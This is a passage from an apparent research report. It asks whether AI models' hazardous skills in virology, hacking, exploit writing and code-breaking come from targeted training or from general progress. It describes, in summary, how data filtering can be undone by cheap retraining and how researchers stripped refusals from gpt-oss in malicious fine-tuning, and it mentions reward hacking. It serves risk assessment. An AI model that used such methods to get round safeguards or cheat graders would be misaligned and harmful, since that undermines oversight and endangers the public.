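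The results also separate the effect of general progress from that of targeted training. The researchers trained protein models of five sizes, with and without viral data. Moving from the smallest to the largest model improved predictions about mutations in viral proteins, but the improvement was 36 per cent as large without viral data (95% confidence interval 13 to 60 per cent). For other proteins, removing the viral data made almost no difference. Without viral data, larger models would therefore still have lacked much of this predictive ability for viral proteins.

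Yet someone who already had the largest filtered model could add the rest of the ability by retraining it for less than $80. The retraining used under 1.4 billion tokens, less than half a per cent of the 315 billion used in pretraining. General training on other proteins accounted for more than 99 per cent of the computing but only about a third of the improvement in ability. Its share of the computing cost is τ in the discussion of joint production, and here it was large enough that even very weak demand could pay for the retraining.

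The cost rises with model size. At the same prices, restoring the basic ability to predict viral sequences cost roughly $15 in a model with 650 million parameters and $47 to $79 in one with 3 billion. Maiwald and colleagues think the cost could become a real obstacle for much larger models. They trained only one model of each kind, so the exact differences between sizes are uncertain.

These experiments show that a skill a model lacks can still be easy to add, but they cover an unusually favourable case, because the viral sequences already existed, mostly in public databases, and only had to be downloaded. If the data had to come from new laboratory work, the effort of retraining would be a poor measure of the effort needed to add the skill. Predicting the effect of a mutation also falls far short of making a pathogen, and Maiwald and colleagues note that no test yet links scores on such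 predictions to actual harm.

Before pretraining gpt-oss, OpenAI roughly halved several of its biology datasets. Wallace and colleagues removed refusals from gpt-oss and from o4-mini, a closed OpenAI model with similar general scores whose biology data hadn't been cut this way. The two models then did about equally well on biology. The researchers suggest that an attacker might therefore gain little by putting biology data back. But they also list restoring the filtered documents as a possible way to raise gpt-oss's scores, and they didn't try it.

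This compares two different models and is not a controlled experiment, so other differences between them could have hidden an effect. Halving a dataset is also a much milder change than removing a subject from it. If a thousand documents explain a fact, a model can probably still learn it from five hundred of them. The result is compatible with the filtering experiments, in which models lost an ability when almost all the relevant data was removed.

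General-purpose AI may make it easier to undo such filtering. GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* argues that filtering slows or deters misuse but doesn't block it, and that language models can help people remove the safeguards from specialised biological models. Maiwald and colleagues' $80 covers only chips. For many people, learning how to retrain a model would be a bigger obstacle, and a capable coding agent could do much of that work for them.

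### Targeted training and general progress

The gpt-oss study offers a rough comparison, in biology, between targeted training and waiting for better models. OpenAI initially compared its fine-tuned model with DeepSeek R1-0528, an open-weight model from May 2025. On tests by SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, the fine-tuned gpt-oss scored about 3 to 5 points higher, even when DeepSeek's model could browse the web.

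Before OpenAI had finished, two more open-weight models came out, Qwen 3 Thinking and Kimi K2. OpenAI found them competitive with the fine-tuned gpt-oss on biology tests relevant to security, although they had no malicious fine-tuning and no web browser. Ordinary competition between AI companies had caught up with the results of OpenAI's targeted training within ten weeks of DeepSeek's release.

The comparison is imperfect. The lead over DeepSeek's model came partly from gpt-oss already being a good model, so fine-tuning may have added less than 3 to 5 points on those tests. But Qwen's and Kimi's developers may have trained on biology for their own reasons, in which case some of the apparent general progress was also targeted. Nobody fine-tuned those models to see how much further they could go.

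A year of general progress probably improved open models' hazardous skills more than OpenAI's targeted training did, but the evidence is indirect. That training, called malicious fine-tuning, left the open-weight model gpt-oss slightly behind OpenAI's o3 on most tests. O'Brien and colleagues cite estimates that open-weight models trail closed ones by 6 to 12 months. If that held for hazardous skills, open models would have matched o3, which was released in April 2025, by about April 2026. However, the estimates describe AI capabilities in general and may not apply to biology or hacking.

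In hacking, targeted training had no detectable effect on gpt-oss and raised the scores of Zhuo and colleagues' smaller models by up to 10 points. General progress seems to have mattered more on the hardest tasks. In mid-2025, every model OpenAI tried failed its simulated network tests without hints, whereas by April 2026 Mythos Preview was making progress on networks AISI had built. But the networks were different, and Mythos Preview is a closed model that may also have had targeted training.

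The protein models showed the opposite, since a small amount of the right data did what a much larger model could not. This is probably because the filtered protein models were already good at their general task and had missed one kind of data, which was easy to obtain. By contrast, gpt-oss lacked skill at long tasks of any kind, and 264 puzzles were a poor way to teach it.

Because RL needs some successes to reinforce, OpenAI's budget and method could produce a much larger gain in a more capable agent from late 2026 than they did in August 2025.

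## What AI companies pay to train, and how far the skills spread

The researchers who tried to make gpt-oss better at hacking had only 264 puzzles to train it on, while AI companies train models on tens of thousands of tasks, mostly to teach skills that customers want. The companies' purchases are a fairly direct record of demand, and the resulting models give some idea of how far a skill spreads beyond the tasks a company paid for.

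### The market for training tasks

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google account for most spending on RL environments. *RL Environments and RL for Science* (Kourabi and Patel, 2026) reports that by January 2026 more than 35 start-ups were selling environments to AI developers, and that most had fewer than 20 employees and no more than three customers. Larger firms such as Mercor and Surge, which used to supply mainly human-labelled data, also sell environments. Developers build their own too, partly to avoid paying the sellers' margins and partly to keep their training priorities secret.

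The people whom Barber and Denain interviewed gave fairly consistent prices for tasks. The other figures vary more with the product.

| Item | Approximate price |
|---|---|
| One task with its grader | $200 to $2,000, rarely $20,000 |
| Copy of an ordinary website | $20,000 |
| Detailed copy of a complex product such as Slack | $300,000 |
| Contract with one supplier | Often six or seven figures a quarter |

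Exclusive rights make a purchase four to five times as expensive.

In September 2025 the news site The Information reported that Anthropic had discussed spending over $1 billion on environments in the following year. At $200 to $2,000 per task, $1 billion would buy 500,000 to 5 million tasks. Mechanize, which makes environments, estimates that training on one task uses about $2,400 of computing, so training on all of them would cost a further $1.2 billion to $12 billion. Barber and Denain put OpenAI's expected spending on computing for research and development in 2026 at about $19 billion.

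Computing budgets have grown since then. OpenAI planned to spend $32 billion on training models in 2026 and about $65 billion in 2027, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI adds 111 billion to its cash burn forecast*. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, although this presumably includes running models for customers as well as training them.

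The market for training data is also growing quickly but is much smaller. Mercor took in $614 million in the first half of 2026, 70 per cent more than a year earlier, and about 91 per cent of that came from model developers. These figures come from The Information, as reported in 茄子 (2026), *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年*. In November Mercor raised $750 million at a valuation of $20 billion. The six largest Chinese developers spend about $500 million a year with American data firms, according to EconoTimes' *Reports Link U.S. Data Vendors to Chinese AI Lab Training* (2026). Both the Mercor and the Chinese figures include training data other than environments, so spending on environments alone must be lower.

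The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt thought that a company might sensibly spend 5% of its budget on training environments (*Trust me bro, just one more RL scale up*, Redwood Research, 2025). In late 2026, 5% of Anthropic's computing bill would be about $2 billion a year.

Covering a single skill costs far less than that. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, trained its V3.2 model on 24,667 coding tasks from the code-sharing site GitHub. At the usual prices, that many tasks would cost between $5 million and $49 million, and Anthropic spends about $50 million on computing in half a day. A leading developer could therefore easily afford tasks for most skills it wanted. But getting good tasks is harder than paying for them. Several of Barber and Denain's interviewees said the main bottleneck is checking quality as production grows, and one founder said that this, rather than a shortage of customers,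 limited the company's revenue.

Developers have also expanded their purchases beyond maths and coding. Coding is still in greatest demand, but purchases for office work are growing fast, covering tasks such as filing an expense report, building a table in a spreadsheet or updating a customer's records. OpenAI has bought copies of hundreds of websites to train an agent that uses a browser. Anthropic concentrated on code for longer, but Kourabi and Patel report that it is now buying more for general computer use and for biology. Mercor's chief executive, Brendan Foody, gives the commercial reason in *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy* (2026): AI companies "want models that do economically valuable work". Foody sells the data for this, but his customers' purchases suggest the same.

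### Why money goes to work that is easy to check

Maths came first because a program can compare the model's answer with the correct one. Much code is also easy to check, because programmers write tests for it. Kourabi and Patel describe a pipeline that starts with 450,000 changes that programmers had made to public software. It keeps only changes that made some of the project's failing tests pass and met other conditions. Fewer than 5 per cent survive, but that still leaves 21,336 tasks, and a language model does most of the setup. A legal memo has no such tests, so a developer has to pay a lawyer to write a marking scheme.

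Reliable checking makes a skill cheaper to train. Barber and Denain's interviewees worried most about reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score without doing the task, for example by finding the answer to a programming problem in a later version of the project. Suppose a task costs $1,000 and training on it uses $2,400 of computing. If half the tasks have graders that are easy to cheat, the company spends $6,800 for each sound task instead of $3,400, and the flawed tasks may teach the model to cheat.

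Easy checking probably also increases demand. Customers can more safely delegate work when they can test the results, and developers can advertise measured improvements. One founder told Barber and Denain that AI companies care most about "what's valuable and what is quantifiable".

Ease of checking affects both demand and difficulty, so it is hard to tell which one explains why a skill exists. Suppose an easily checked skill is worth $10 million to buyers and costs $5 million to train, while a skill that is hard to check is worth $2 million and costs $20 million. Developers will train only the first. The second would still be missing if only its value rose to $10 million, or if only its cost fell to $5 million. Someone who saw only which skills exist could therefore explain the difference equally well by demand or by difficulty. The same problem arises with hacking, because a program can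 verify many attacks and security companies will pay for the skill.

Comparing maths with office work helps a little to separate the effects of demand and difficulty. Maths is easier to check, yet one interviewee thought that purchases of maths tasks might be shrinking, and a founder said that maths tasks transfer less well to other skills. Developers are also paying for office tasks, which are harder to grade. This suggests that once checking is good enough, demand has more influence on where the money goes. However, models were already very good at ordinary maths by then, so they may have had little left to learn from more easy problems.

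Demand can also make work easier to check. Mercor pays about two thirds of its revenue to contractors, including doctors, lawyers and researchers, and much of what they produce is marking schemes. A skill that looks hard to train because nobody can grade it automatically may become trainable if enough customers want it. That is less likely when the only reliable check is a long laboratory experiment.

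### Do benchmark scores rise together?

If training in one skill improves most others, models that do well on one benchmark should do well on the rest. Psychologists have studied the same pattern in people for over a century. In psychology, "general intelligence" describes correlations between abilities, not the number of abilities someone has (Krakauer, *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, 2026).

Epoch AI looked for such a general factor using principal component analysis, a method that reduces many test scores to a few weighted sums. The first component is

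w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

where each *x* is a model's score on one test. The method picks the weights, *w*, that make this sum differ as much as possible between models, with the squares of the weights adding up to 1. The next component captures as much as possible of the remaining variation and is uncorrelated with the first.

Epoch AI included benchmarks created since 2023 and models with at least eight scores. The first component accounted for about half of the variation. All its weights were positive and the larger ones were similar in size, so it was close to a plain average of the scores. Epoch AI filled in the many missing scores from the nearest matches in the data, which may have made the general factor look stronger than it is.

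The second component was much smaller, and barely larger than random numbers would produce. The table lists the tests with the largest weights.

| Test | What the model does | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| TheAgentCompany | Office jobs in a simulated company | 0.42 |
| OSUniverse | Operates a desktop computer | 0.37 |
| OSWorld | Operates a desktop computer | 0.35 |
| Factorio Learning Environment | Builds factories in a video game | 0.33 |
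| Video-MME | Answers questions about videos | −0.35 |
| VPCT | Predicts simple physics from pictures | −0.28 |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | Solves research-level maths problems | −0.26 |

A high score on this component means a model is better at long computer tasks, and worse at vision and advanced maths, than its general level would suggest. The five highest-scoring models were all versions of Anthropic's Claude, and the five lowest were all OpenAI's, so Epoch AI named the component "Claudiness". The pattern fits Anthropic's known priorities, which suggests that companies get the skills they invest in. But a company's models also share training methods and pretraining data, which could give them a common profile without anyone intending it. The data end in late 2025, and a company can later invest in the skills its models lacked.

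Epoch AI's rank correlations also point to a general factor, since the median was only slightly higher between tests in the same category (0.79) than between tests in different categories (0.68). In people, the average correlation between tests of different abilities is about 0.45 to 0.50, according to *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (2024). The correlations are higher for AI models, but the wide range of release dates inflates them. One benchmark includes both GPT-2 XL from 2019 and Claude Opus 4.5 from 2025, and the newer model would score higher on almost any test.

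A simple calculation shows how much release dates could matter. Suppose two tests have a correlation of *r* with each other, and each has a correlation of *d* with release date. The correlation that remains after allowing for date is

(*r* − *d*²) / (1 − *d*²)

If *r* is 0.73, the median across all the tests, and *d* is 0.7, the remaining correlation is 0.47, about the same as in people. If *d* is 0.85, the remaining correlation is only 0.03. A fairly small change in *d* therefore changes the result from a strong general factor to almost none. Allowing for date can also remove too much, because if general ability really has risen over time, that rise is part of what the researcher wants to measure.

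### Unplanned skills and tests that became targets

Individual skills sometimes offer clearer evidence. In April 2025, users of OpenAI's model o3 found that it could often work out where a photo was taken, sometimes from little more than plants and a stretch of road. People can enjoy this as a game, but a stalker could also use it to find someone. OpenAI had trained o3 to zoom in on images and reason about them, and pretraining had presumably taught it a lot about what places look like. The model may well have needed no specific training to locate photos, although outsiders can't rule out that OpenAI included some location tasks.

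ARC-AGI-1 is a set of visual puzzles meant to test reasoning on unfamiliar problems. OpenAI's GPT-4o scored about 5 per cent in 2024. That December, an early version of o3 scored 76 per cent after OpenAI had trained it on most of the public practice puzzles. The version OpenAI released the following April scored 53 per cent at its medium setting, and OpenAI said it hadn't trained that version directly on the puzzles. Training on the puzzles may explain some of the 23-point difference, but the early version also used far more computing per puzzle. Most of the rise from 5 per cent seems to have come from better general reasoning, unless the released model had learned from copies of the puzzles on the web.

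Office skills are a better example of improvement that followed spending. Kourabi and Patel attribute AI companies' advertised gains in making spreadsheets and slides directly to additional RL training. They also believe access to suitable environments did much to improve two Chinese models, Kimi K2 Thinking and GLM-4.6. Neither claim comes from a controlled comparison, but specific practice is a plausible cause, because a model that can already write and program still has to learn where the buttons are in a given office application.

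### Bought separately or lifted together

Millidge, who suspected that Anthropic had trained Mythos Preview on cyberattacks, thinks models are better at some skills than others because companies have built training environments for only some of them. OpenAI's recent history gives this view some support. According to Kourabi and Patel, OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on the same pretrained model, GPT-4o, so about 18 months of improvement came from later training. But OpenAI was also using much more computing for RL, and the improvement may have come more from the amount of practice than from the choice of tasks.

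The opposing view is that larger training runs improve nearly every skill, with only minor differences in level between skills. Language models have done something like this before. Epoch AI notes that models trained only to predict the next word of fairly unfiltered web text overtook systems built for particular language tasks. It also gives a counterexample, AlphaGo, which played the board game Go better than any human but could do nothing else. Today's models are much more like those general language models than like AlphaGo, though developers now also train them heavily on chosen tasks.

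If companies have to pay to train each skill separately, a skill that no customer wants should fall further behind as models improve. But if training improves nearly every skill, that one should keep improving at roughly the same pace as the others. Epoch AI suggests testing this with a new benchmark of something unusual that hasn't leaked into training data. However, outsiders don't know what is unusual for a model, because they don't know what its developer trained it on.

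Greenblatt's argument makes the general trend harder to use as evidence for either side. He argued that better training environments had already driven a substantial part of AI progress in late 2024 and 2025. He was replying to people who expected in 2025 that progress would speed up sharply once companies replaced poor environments with good ones. In his view, steady trends are the sum of many advances that each feel like a breakthrough to the people working on them, so further improvements in environments would mostly keep progress on its existing path.

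One objection is that companies had only just begun to take environments seriously, so most of the benefit was still to come. Greenblatt answered that the additional effort would be diverted from other projects that were almost as useful. Another objection is that AI models might soon build their own environments. He expected this to help gradually, because models can assist people with the work long before they can do it alone. He did not rule out a large breakthrough, and guessed that AI had had perhaps two in about 20 years.

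If he is right, steady progress across many benchmarks doesn't show that skills spread by themselves, since companies may have been paying for many of the improvements. His argument is also about overall progress, particularly in software engineering, and a single skill can behave differently. If a developer moves 1 per cent of its environment budget to a skill it had ignored, the average over all skills will hardly change, but that skill could improve very quickly, with little warning for anyone watching only the general trend.

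### Why spending and skill can rise together

Even a complete list of purchases would not show how much each one improved a model. Reinforcement learning doesn't work on tasks a model always fails, so companies tend to pay for training in a skill when it is already emerging. Suppose a general model's score on a task rises from 0 to 3 per cent, the company then buys 5,000 similar tasks, and the next model scores 60 per cent. The purchase may have caused most of that rise, but general improvements in the next model might have produced much of it without the new tasks.

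Transfer causes the opposite error. If coding practice improves hacking, a model can become better at hacking without any spending on hacking itself, as in the earlier case of joint production. Customers paid for the coding practice, so it would be misleading to call the hacking skill free, but it would also be wrong to treat their spending as demand for hacking.

The choice of benchmarks adds another bias. Epoch AI suspects that tests on which the best models do badly get the most attention, which would give developers a reason to work on them. People also tend to build tests for skills that someone values, so skills that nobody values may go unmeasured. A graph of spending against benchmark scores would therefore leave out many of the cases in which nobody paid for a skill, and those cases are the most useful for deciding whether skills appear only when someone pays for them.

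To separate the effect of demand from that of difficulty, economists would look for a change in spending unrelated to how promising a skill was. Something close to this happened in 2025, when Meta absorbed most of Scale AI, then one of the largest suppliers of training data. Several of Meta's rivals largely stopped buying from Scale because they did not want Meta to see what data they needed. If they had gone without that data for a year, researchers could have checked whether the affected skills fell behind. But other suppliers took over much of the business, and the contracts are private.

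A developer could get a much better answer by training two copies of a model, one with a set of environments and one without, and testing both on a wide range of other skills. Developers probably already run such comparisons when deciding what to buy, but if they published the results, their competitors would learn which environments are worth buying.

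## Sudden gains in hacking and code-breaking in 2026

Anthropic has not released such a comparison for Claude Mythos Preview, so outsiders have to infer the source of its hacking skill from test scores and the company's statements about its training. They have more evidence now than in April 2026, because the company has since run the same tests on several related models.

### Two accounts of Mythos Preview

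The jump was largest in writing exploits. Mythos Preview succeeded 181 times on the Firefox flaws, compared with twice for its predecessor, Claude Opus 4.6. Carlini and colleagues also ran both models on about 7,000 entry points into open-source programs and graded the worst crash at each one on a five-level severity scale. Opus 4.6 got no higher than the third level, which it reached once. Mythos Preview reached the fifth, complete control of the program, on ten targets. Epoch AI combined about fifteen security tests into one index and estimated that Mythos Preview was about 7 months ahead of the trend (90% interval 3 to 13), largely because of four tests that involve exploits or long attacks.

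Anthropic said it had not explicitly trained the model for these skills, but Millidge suspected that the company had included security tasks in RL. He thought this would have been easy because Anthropic already had graders and practice systems for hacking from its safety audits. The two accounts may conflict less than they appear to, because a model that practises repairing memory errors also learns something about exploiting them, and a company could honestly describe that practice as coding.

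Millidge's main evidence was the pattern of gains, which he described as huge in hacking, substantial in software engineering and smaller in most other areas. A forum post, *Claude Mythos Preview*, lists scores that allow a rough check of this pattern.

| Test | What it measures | Opus 4.6 | Mythos Preview | Fall in failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Pro | Harder programming tasks | 53.4% | 77.8% | 52% |
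| SWE-bench Verified | Programming tasks | 80.8% | 93.9% | 68% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | Command-line work | 65.4% | 82.0% | 48% |
| CyberGym | Reproducing known software flaws | 66.6% | 83.1% | 49% |
| GPQA Diamond | Science questions | 91.3% | 94.6% | 38% |

Failures on CyberGym fell about as much as failures on the programming tests. Epoch AI uses a later score of 74% for Opus 4.6, which would reduce the fall in CyberGym failures to about 35%. Millidge's description therefore fits exploit writing much better than hacking as a whole.

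Even the jump in exploit writing may come from steadily improving reliability over a chain of steps. If *P* is the chance that the whole chain works and *n* is the number of equally hard, independent steps, the chance of failing at any one step is roughly

f ≈ −ln(*P*) / *n*

When two models take the same test, *n* cancels out of the comparison. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reports results on ExploitGym, a set of 898 known flaws. Opus 4.6 exploited 15 of them and Mythos Preview exploited 157. By this formula, failures per step fell by about 57 per cent, in line with the programming tests. The close match is partly luck, because real steps differ in difficulty and depend on one another. Still, a tenfold jump in exploits is about what we would expect from the general improvement.

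The Firefox result is harder to explain this way, because failures per step would have had to fall by more than 90 per cent. But the 250 Firefox trials were not separate problems. According to Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.8, a published report on the model's abilities and risks, the model surveys the available crashes and picks one to develop. A model that had learned to recognise the most usable flaw could succeed with it repeatedly.

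Mythos Preview's general ability was also ahead of trend. *Over eight months of progress in two* used Epoch AI's general index and found that Anthropic had made at least half a year's normal progress in two months. If general ability and hacking were both several months ahead of trend, security training explains less of the gain in hacking, but Epoch AI's 7-month estimate is too uncertain to show how much less.

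### What GPT-5.5 adds

The AI Security Institute (AISI) reported in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* that Anthropic's model solved 73 per cent of its expert-level security puzzles. The model was also the first to complete a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. AISI estimates that the attack would take a person 20 hours. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then became the second model to complete it and did slightly better on the puzzles, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. The similar results suggest that Anthropic had done nothing unusual, and AISI took them as evidence that hacking skill increasingly emerges as a by-product of general progress.

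GPT-5.5 is weaker evidence for that view than it appears. OpenAI had already trained GPT-5.3-Codex directly to find software flaws, and it may have given GPT-5.5 similar training. If so, two companies reached similar results because both had trained for them.

The models may also have been less evenly matched than they appeared in early tests. Epoch AI notes that some testers had used an early version of Mythos Preview and that several of the tests were too easy to separate the best models. It estimates that GPT-5.5 was about 3 months ahead of trend, with an interval of 1 to 5 months. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5 reports that GPT-5.5 averaged 4.44 and Mythos Preview 9.90 on ExploitBench, which awards up to 16 points for progress towards an exploit against Chrome's JavaScript engine. Every model ran in the same simple scaffold, so GPT-5.5 might have done better with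 OpenAI's own tools.

The stronger version of Mythos Preview, which Anthropic gave to its partners, also completed an industrial-control simulation that the version AISI tested first had failed to complete. Nobody outside Anthropic knows what training the model received between the two versions. The improvement could have come from a few more weeks of training on ordinary software or from a few weeks of training on attacks.

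Hacking skill was already improving quickly before either model appeared. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack simulations* reports that in November 2025 AISI estimated that cyber capabilities were doubling every eight months, and by February 2026 it had shortened that estimate to 4.7 months. Both new models did better than even the faster estimate predicted. AISI could not yet tell whether this was a new trend or a single jump.

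### Later models without security training

Claude Opus 5, released in July 2026, provides better evidence because Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) states that the company "did not deliberately train" it on cybersecurity tasks. If security training caused most of Mythos Preview's jump, Opus 5 should have scored far below it. The table gives scores with safeguards off, from Anthropic's system cards.

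| Model | ExploitBench, average out of 16 | Firefox trials with a full exploit | Targets under complete control, of about 830 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 3.66 | 1.2% | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5.56 | 8.8% | 0 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 9.90 | 70.8% | 12 |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 10.80 | 88.4% | 13 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 10.14 | 52.4% | 4 |

Opus 5 slightly beat Mythos Preview on ExploitBench and reached about three quarters of that model's success rate on Firefox. It did much worse at taking complete control of programs when it first had to find their flaws. In AISI's company-network simulation, an early version of Opus 5 succeeded in 8 of 10 attempts. If Anthropic's statement is accurate, a general-purpose model can acquire most of Mythos Preview's hacking skill without deliberate security training.

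Claude Sonnet 5, a smaller model than Opus 5, produced no complete exploits on ExploitBench, whereas Opus 5 produced 99 in 410 attempts. Anthropic attributes both models' security skills to general ability. It did not aim to make either model good at hacking, so general ability probably accounts for most of the difference.

A weakness in the evidence from Opus 5 is that Anthropic trained the model partly on data generated by other models. If a Mythos model generated some of that data, Opus 5 could have inherited skills that someone had trained into Mythos on purpose. The system card doesn't identify the models that generated the data.

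Opus 5 found flaws in 79.4 per cent of the open-source targets, almost the same as Mythos 5's 80 per cent, but turned far fewer of them into complete exploits. The two models are comparable on many general tests. SecurityWeek reports that Anthropic attributed the shortfall to its deliberate choice to avoid training Opus 5 directly on offensive tasks. That explains the gap only if Mythos 5 had some relevant training that Opus 5 lacked. Mythos 5 may instead be better at sustained work. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *Claude Opus 5* that Opus 5 nearly kept up with Mythos 5 on ExploitGym when both had two hours per task, but fell behind when they had six.

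General progress therefore seems to explain most of Mythos Preview's jump, though security training may have made it better at the last stages of an exploit. This conclusion depends heavily on Anthropic's description of Opus 5. It also concerns models that already program very well, unlike gpt-oss in OpenAI's fine-tuning experiment, so it doesn't show that security training would achieve little today.

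### Trying to hold hacking back in Opus 4.7

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.7 a week after announcing Mythos Preview. Anthropic's *Claude Opus 4.7* says the company had "experimented with efforts to differentially reduce" the model's cyber capabilities, the reverse of targeted training. If a developer can weaken a model's hacking while improving its programming, the developer partly chooses which skills a training run produces, and better coding need not bring better hacking.

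Programming improved between Claude Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. The Decoder's *Anthropic’s Claude Opus 4.7 makes a big leap in coding* reports that the SWE-bench Pro score rose from 53.4 to 64.3 per cent, so failures fell by about 23 per cent. On CyberGym, Opus 4.7 scored 73.1 per cent with safeguards off.

How far Opus 4.7's score of 73.1 per cent fell short depends on which Opus 4.6 score is used as the baseline. From the later figure of 74 per cent, a 23 per cent fall in failures would have brought Opus 4.7 to about 80 per cent, 7 points above its actual score. From the original figure of 66.6 per cent, the same calculation predicts about 74 per cent, which almost eliminates the gap. Epoch AI took the later figure from a note in the Opus 4.7 system card, so that figure is more likely to have been measured under the same conditions as the new model's score. The scores therefore suggest some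 reduction in hacking skill.

They still don't show that Anthropic's efforts caused the lag. The company hasn't published scores for a version of Opus 4.7 trained without those efforts, or said what it changed and how hard it tried. The lag might also have appeared without them, because programming practice may have concentrated on skills that help little with hacking. CyberGym is also a poor measure here, since Epoch AI suspects that the best models are already close to the highest score it allows.

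Other results don't show a decline in every hacking skill. Cheng and colleagues had models attack 12 smart contracts, programs that hold and move cryptocurrency, in a local simulation. On one contract, only Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7 succeeded. On the Firefox test, Opus 4.7 made at least partial progress in 35.2 per cent of trials, compared with 8.8 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4.6, a smaller and older model. Anthropic may have slowed the growth of some hacking skills while others continued to improve.

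With the released model's safeguards on, Opus 4.7 scored only 7.1 per cent on CyberGym because they blocked requests. That score reflects what an ordinary customer could get from the model, although the skill remained in its weights.

### Paying for the search

The surge in reported software flaws after April may reflect more spending on searches as well as a new capability, since it coincided with Anthropic's offer of up to $100 million in credits to its partners. Carlini and colleagues report that a thousand runs on OpenBSD, an operating system with a reputation for security, cost under $20,000 and turned up a 27-year-old flaw and several dozen other findings. At that price, $100 million would pay for 5,000 searches of the same size.

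The run that found the old flaw cost less than $50. Carlini and colleagues caution that this figure makes sense only in hindsight, because nobody could have known which of the thousand runs would succeed. A search budget has to cover all the failed runs too, so the number of flaws people find depends heavily on spending.

Earlier models could already find flaws. Opus 4.6 had sent Firefox's developers 112 bug reports, all correct. The start-up AISLE says even some small open-weight models can recognise several of the flaws Anthropic used to demonstrate Mythos Preview. But recognising a flaw in a short piece of code is much easier than finding it among millions of lines, so AISLE's result doesn't show that a small model could have done the whole search.

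The maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, had already checked its code with several AI scanners before Mythos Preview examined it. According to Epoch AI, Mythos Preview then found one low-severity flaw and made four false reports. The lead maintainer, Daniel Stenberg, saw no evidence that it was better at finding problems than the earlier tools. Those tools may have been nearly as good as Mythos Preview, or curl, one of the most heavily checked programs in the world, may have had few flaws left to find.

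Other partners were more impressed. The security company Palo Alto Networks said that frontier models, including OpenAI's, had done a year's worth of its usual security testing in under three weeks. Epoch AI thinks that Mythos Preview's advantage in finding flaws came mostly from making fewer false reports and judging severity better. That saves human reviewers time, so a fixed budget goes further even if the model is no better at spotting flaws.

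Separating the effect of the model from the effect of money would require testing Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview on the same programs with the same budget. Anthropic came close to this when it ran each model once on each of 7,000 entry points. Mythos Preview caused 595 crashes at the two lowest severity levels, a little more than twice the roughly 250 to 275 that Opus 4.6 caused. The ratio was much larger for the Firefox exploits.

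### A government buys the skill openly

DARPA, the US Defense Department's research agency, publicly funded work on a similar skill. Its AI Cyber Challenge ran from 2023 to 2025 and offered about $29.5 million in prizes for automatic systems that find and repair flaws in open-source software. Team Atlanta, a group of university and Samsung researchers, won the $4 million first prize in August 2025.

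By DARPA's final count, the finalists' systems found 54 of the flaws that the organisers had planted, or 86 per cent, up from 37 per cent in the semi-final a year earlier. They repaired 43 of the 54 and also found 18 real flaws that the organisers had not planted. The average cost was about $152 per task. The prize money would have paid for about 194,000 tasks at that rate, so running the systems cost little compared with developing them.

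The teams mostly built software that combined commercial language models with older tools for testing programs. DARPA's money therefore went largely into getting more out of models that AI companies had trained for other customers. Those models also improved between the semi-final and the final, and the two rounds used different tasks, so the prizes account for only part of the rise from 37 to 86 per cent.

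An earlier DARPA contest helps to show the role of difficulty. In 2016 the agency's Cyber Grand Challenge paid $2 million to the winner among machines that competed to find, exploit and repair software flaws. The organisers had to write special programs for a stripped-down operating system because the machines could not handle ordinary software. DARPA wanted much the same skill in both contests, but by 2025 language models and better testing tools had made it possible for machines to work on real programs.

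Both contests were about defence, and the later one rewarded repairs without requiring working exploits. The later contest shows that an openly announced buyer can get useful security tools within two years when the underlying models are good enough. It is weaker evidence of what the same money would have bought in 2016.

### Two factoring records in 16 days

RSA, a widely used encryption system, depends on the difficulty of recovering two prime numbers from their product. Researchers measure progress with a public list of challenge numbers, and from 2020 until September 2026 the longest that anyone had factored was 829 bits. *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (2026), on the website PostQuantum.com, reports two new records that month. Eric Lu of the AI company Cognition factored an 862-bit number on 3 September with the company's coding agent, Devin. Stephen Weis of Anthropic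 factored an 896-bit number on 19 September with Claude. The agents adapted existing open-source software to graphics chips and ran it on idle machines.

Each record needed about 2.6 times as much work as the one before, by the standard formula for the running time of the best published method. An 896-bit number therefore takes nearly seven times as much work as an 829-bit one. Improvements in chips over six years could account for much of that increase. The records required a lot of engineering and computing, but no new mathematics.

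RSA Laboratories, which published the list, once offered $75,000 for factoring the 896-bit number, but the computing alone would have cost far more. It withdrew the offer in 2007. The 829-bit record took the equivalent of about 2,700 years on a single processor core, which would cost roughly $470,000 at an assumed 2 cents an hour. With the same software and processors, the 896-bit number would have cost over $3 million.

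In 2026 Lu and Weis had agents that could do much of the programming, and they had computers that would otherwise have stood idle. Nothing in the account suggests that either man's employer had trained its agent for factoring. The effort specific to factoring went into choosing the problem and supplying the machines, so the demand was for a new use of an existing skill. Both men worked for companies that sell coding agents, so their employers had something to gain from the publicity.

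It is less clear how much the agents mattered. The value of the computing time and the amount of human guidance are unknown. A specialist with the same machines might have broken the record without an agent, perhaps more slowly. Nobody seems to have tried an older agent on the same task. Six years without a new record could mean that factoring was hard or that few people thought another record was worth the trouble.

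Weis said that 1,024-bit keys are now vulnerable to many organisations with large numbers of data-centre chips. According to the formula, breaking one takes about 30 times as much work as factoring the 896-bit number. That is too much for most individuals but not for a large company. Most websites switched to 2,048-bit keys more than a decade ago, so the danger is mainly to old equipment.

### Weaknesses in widely used cryptography

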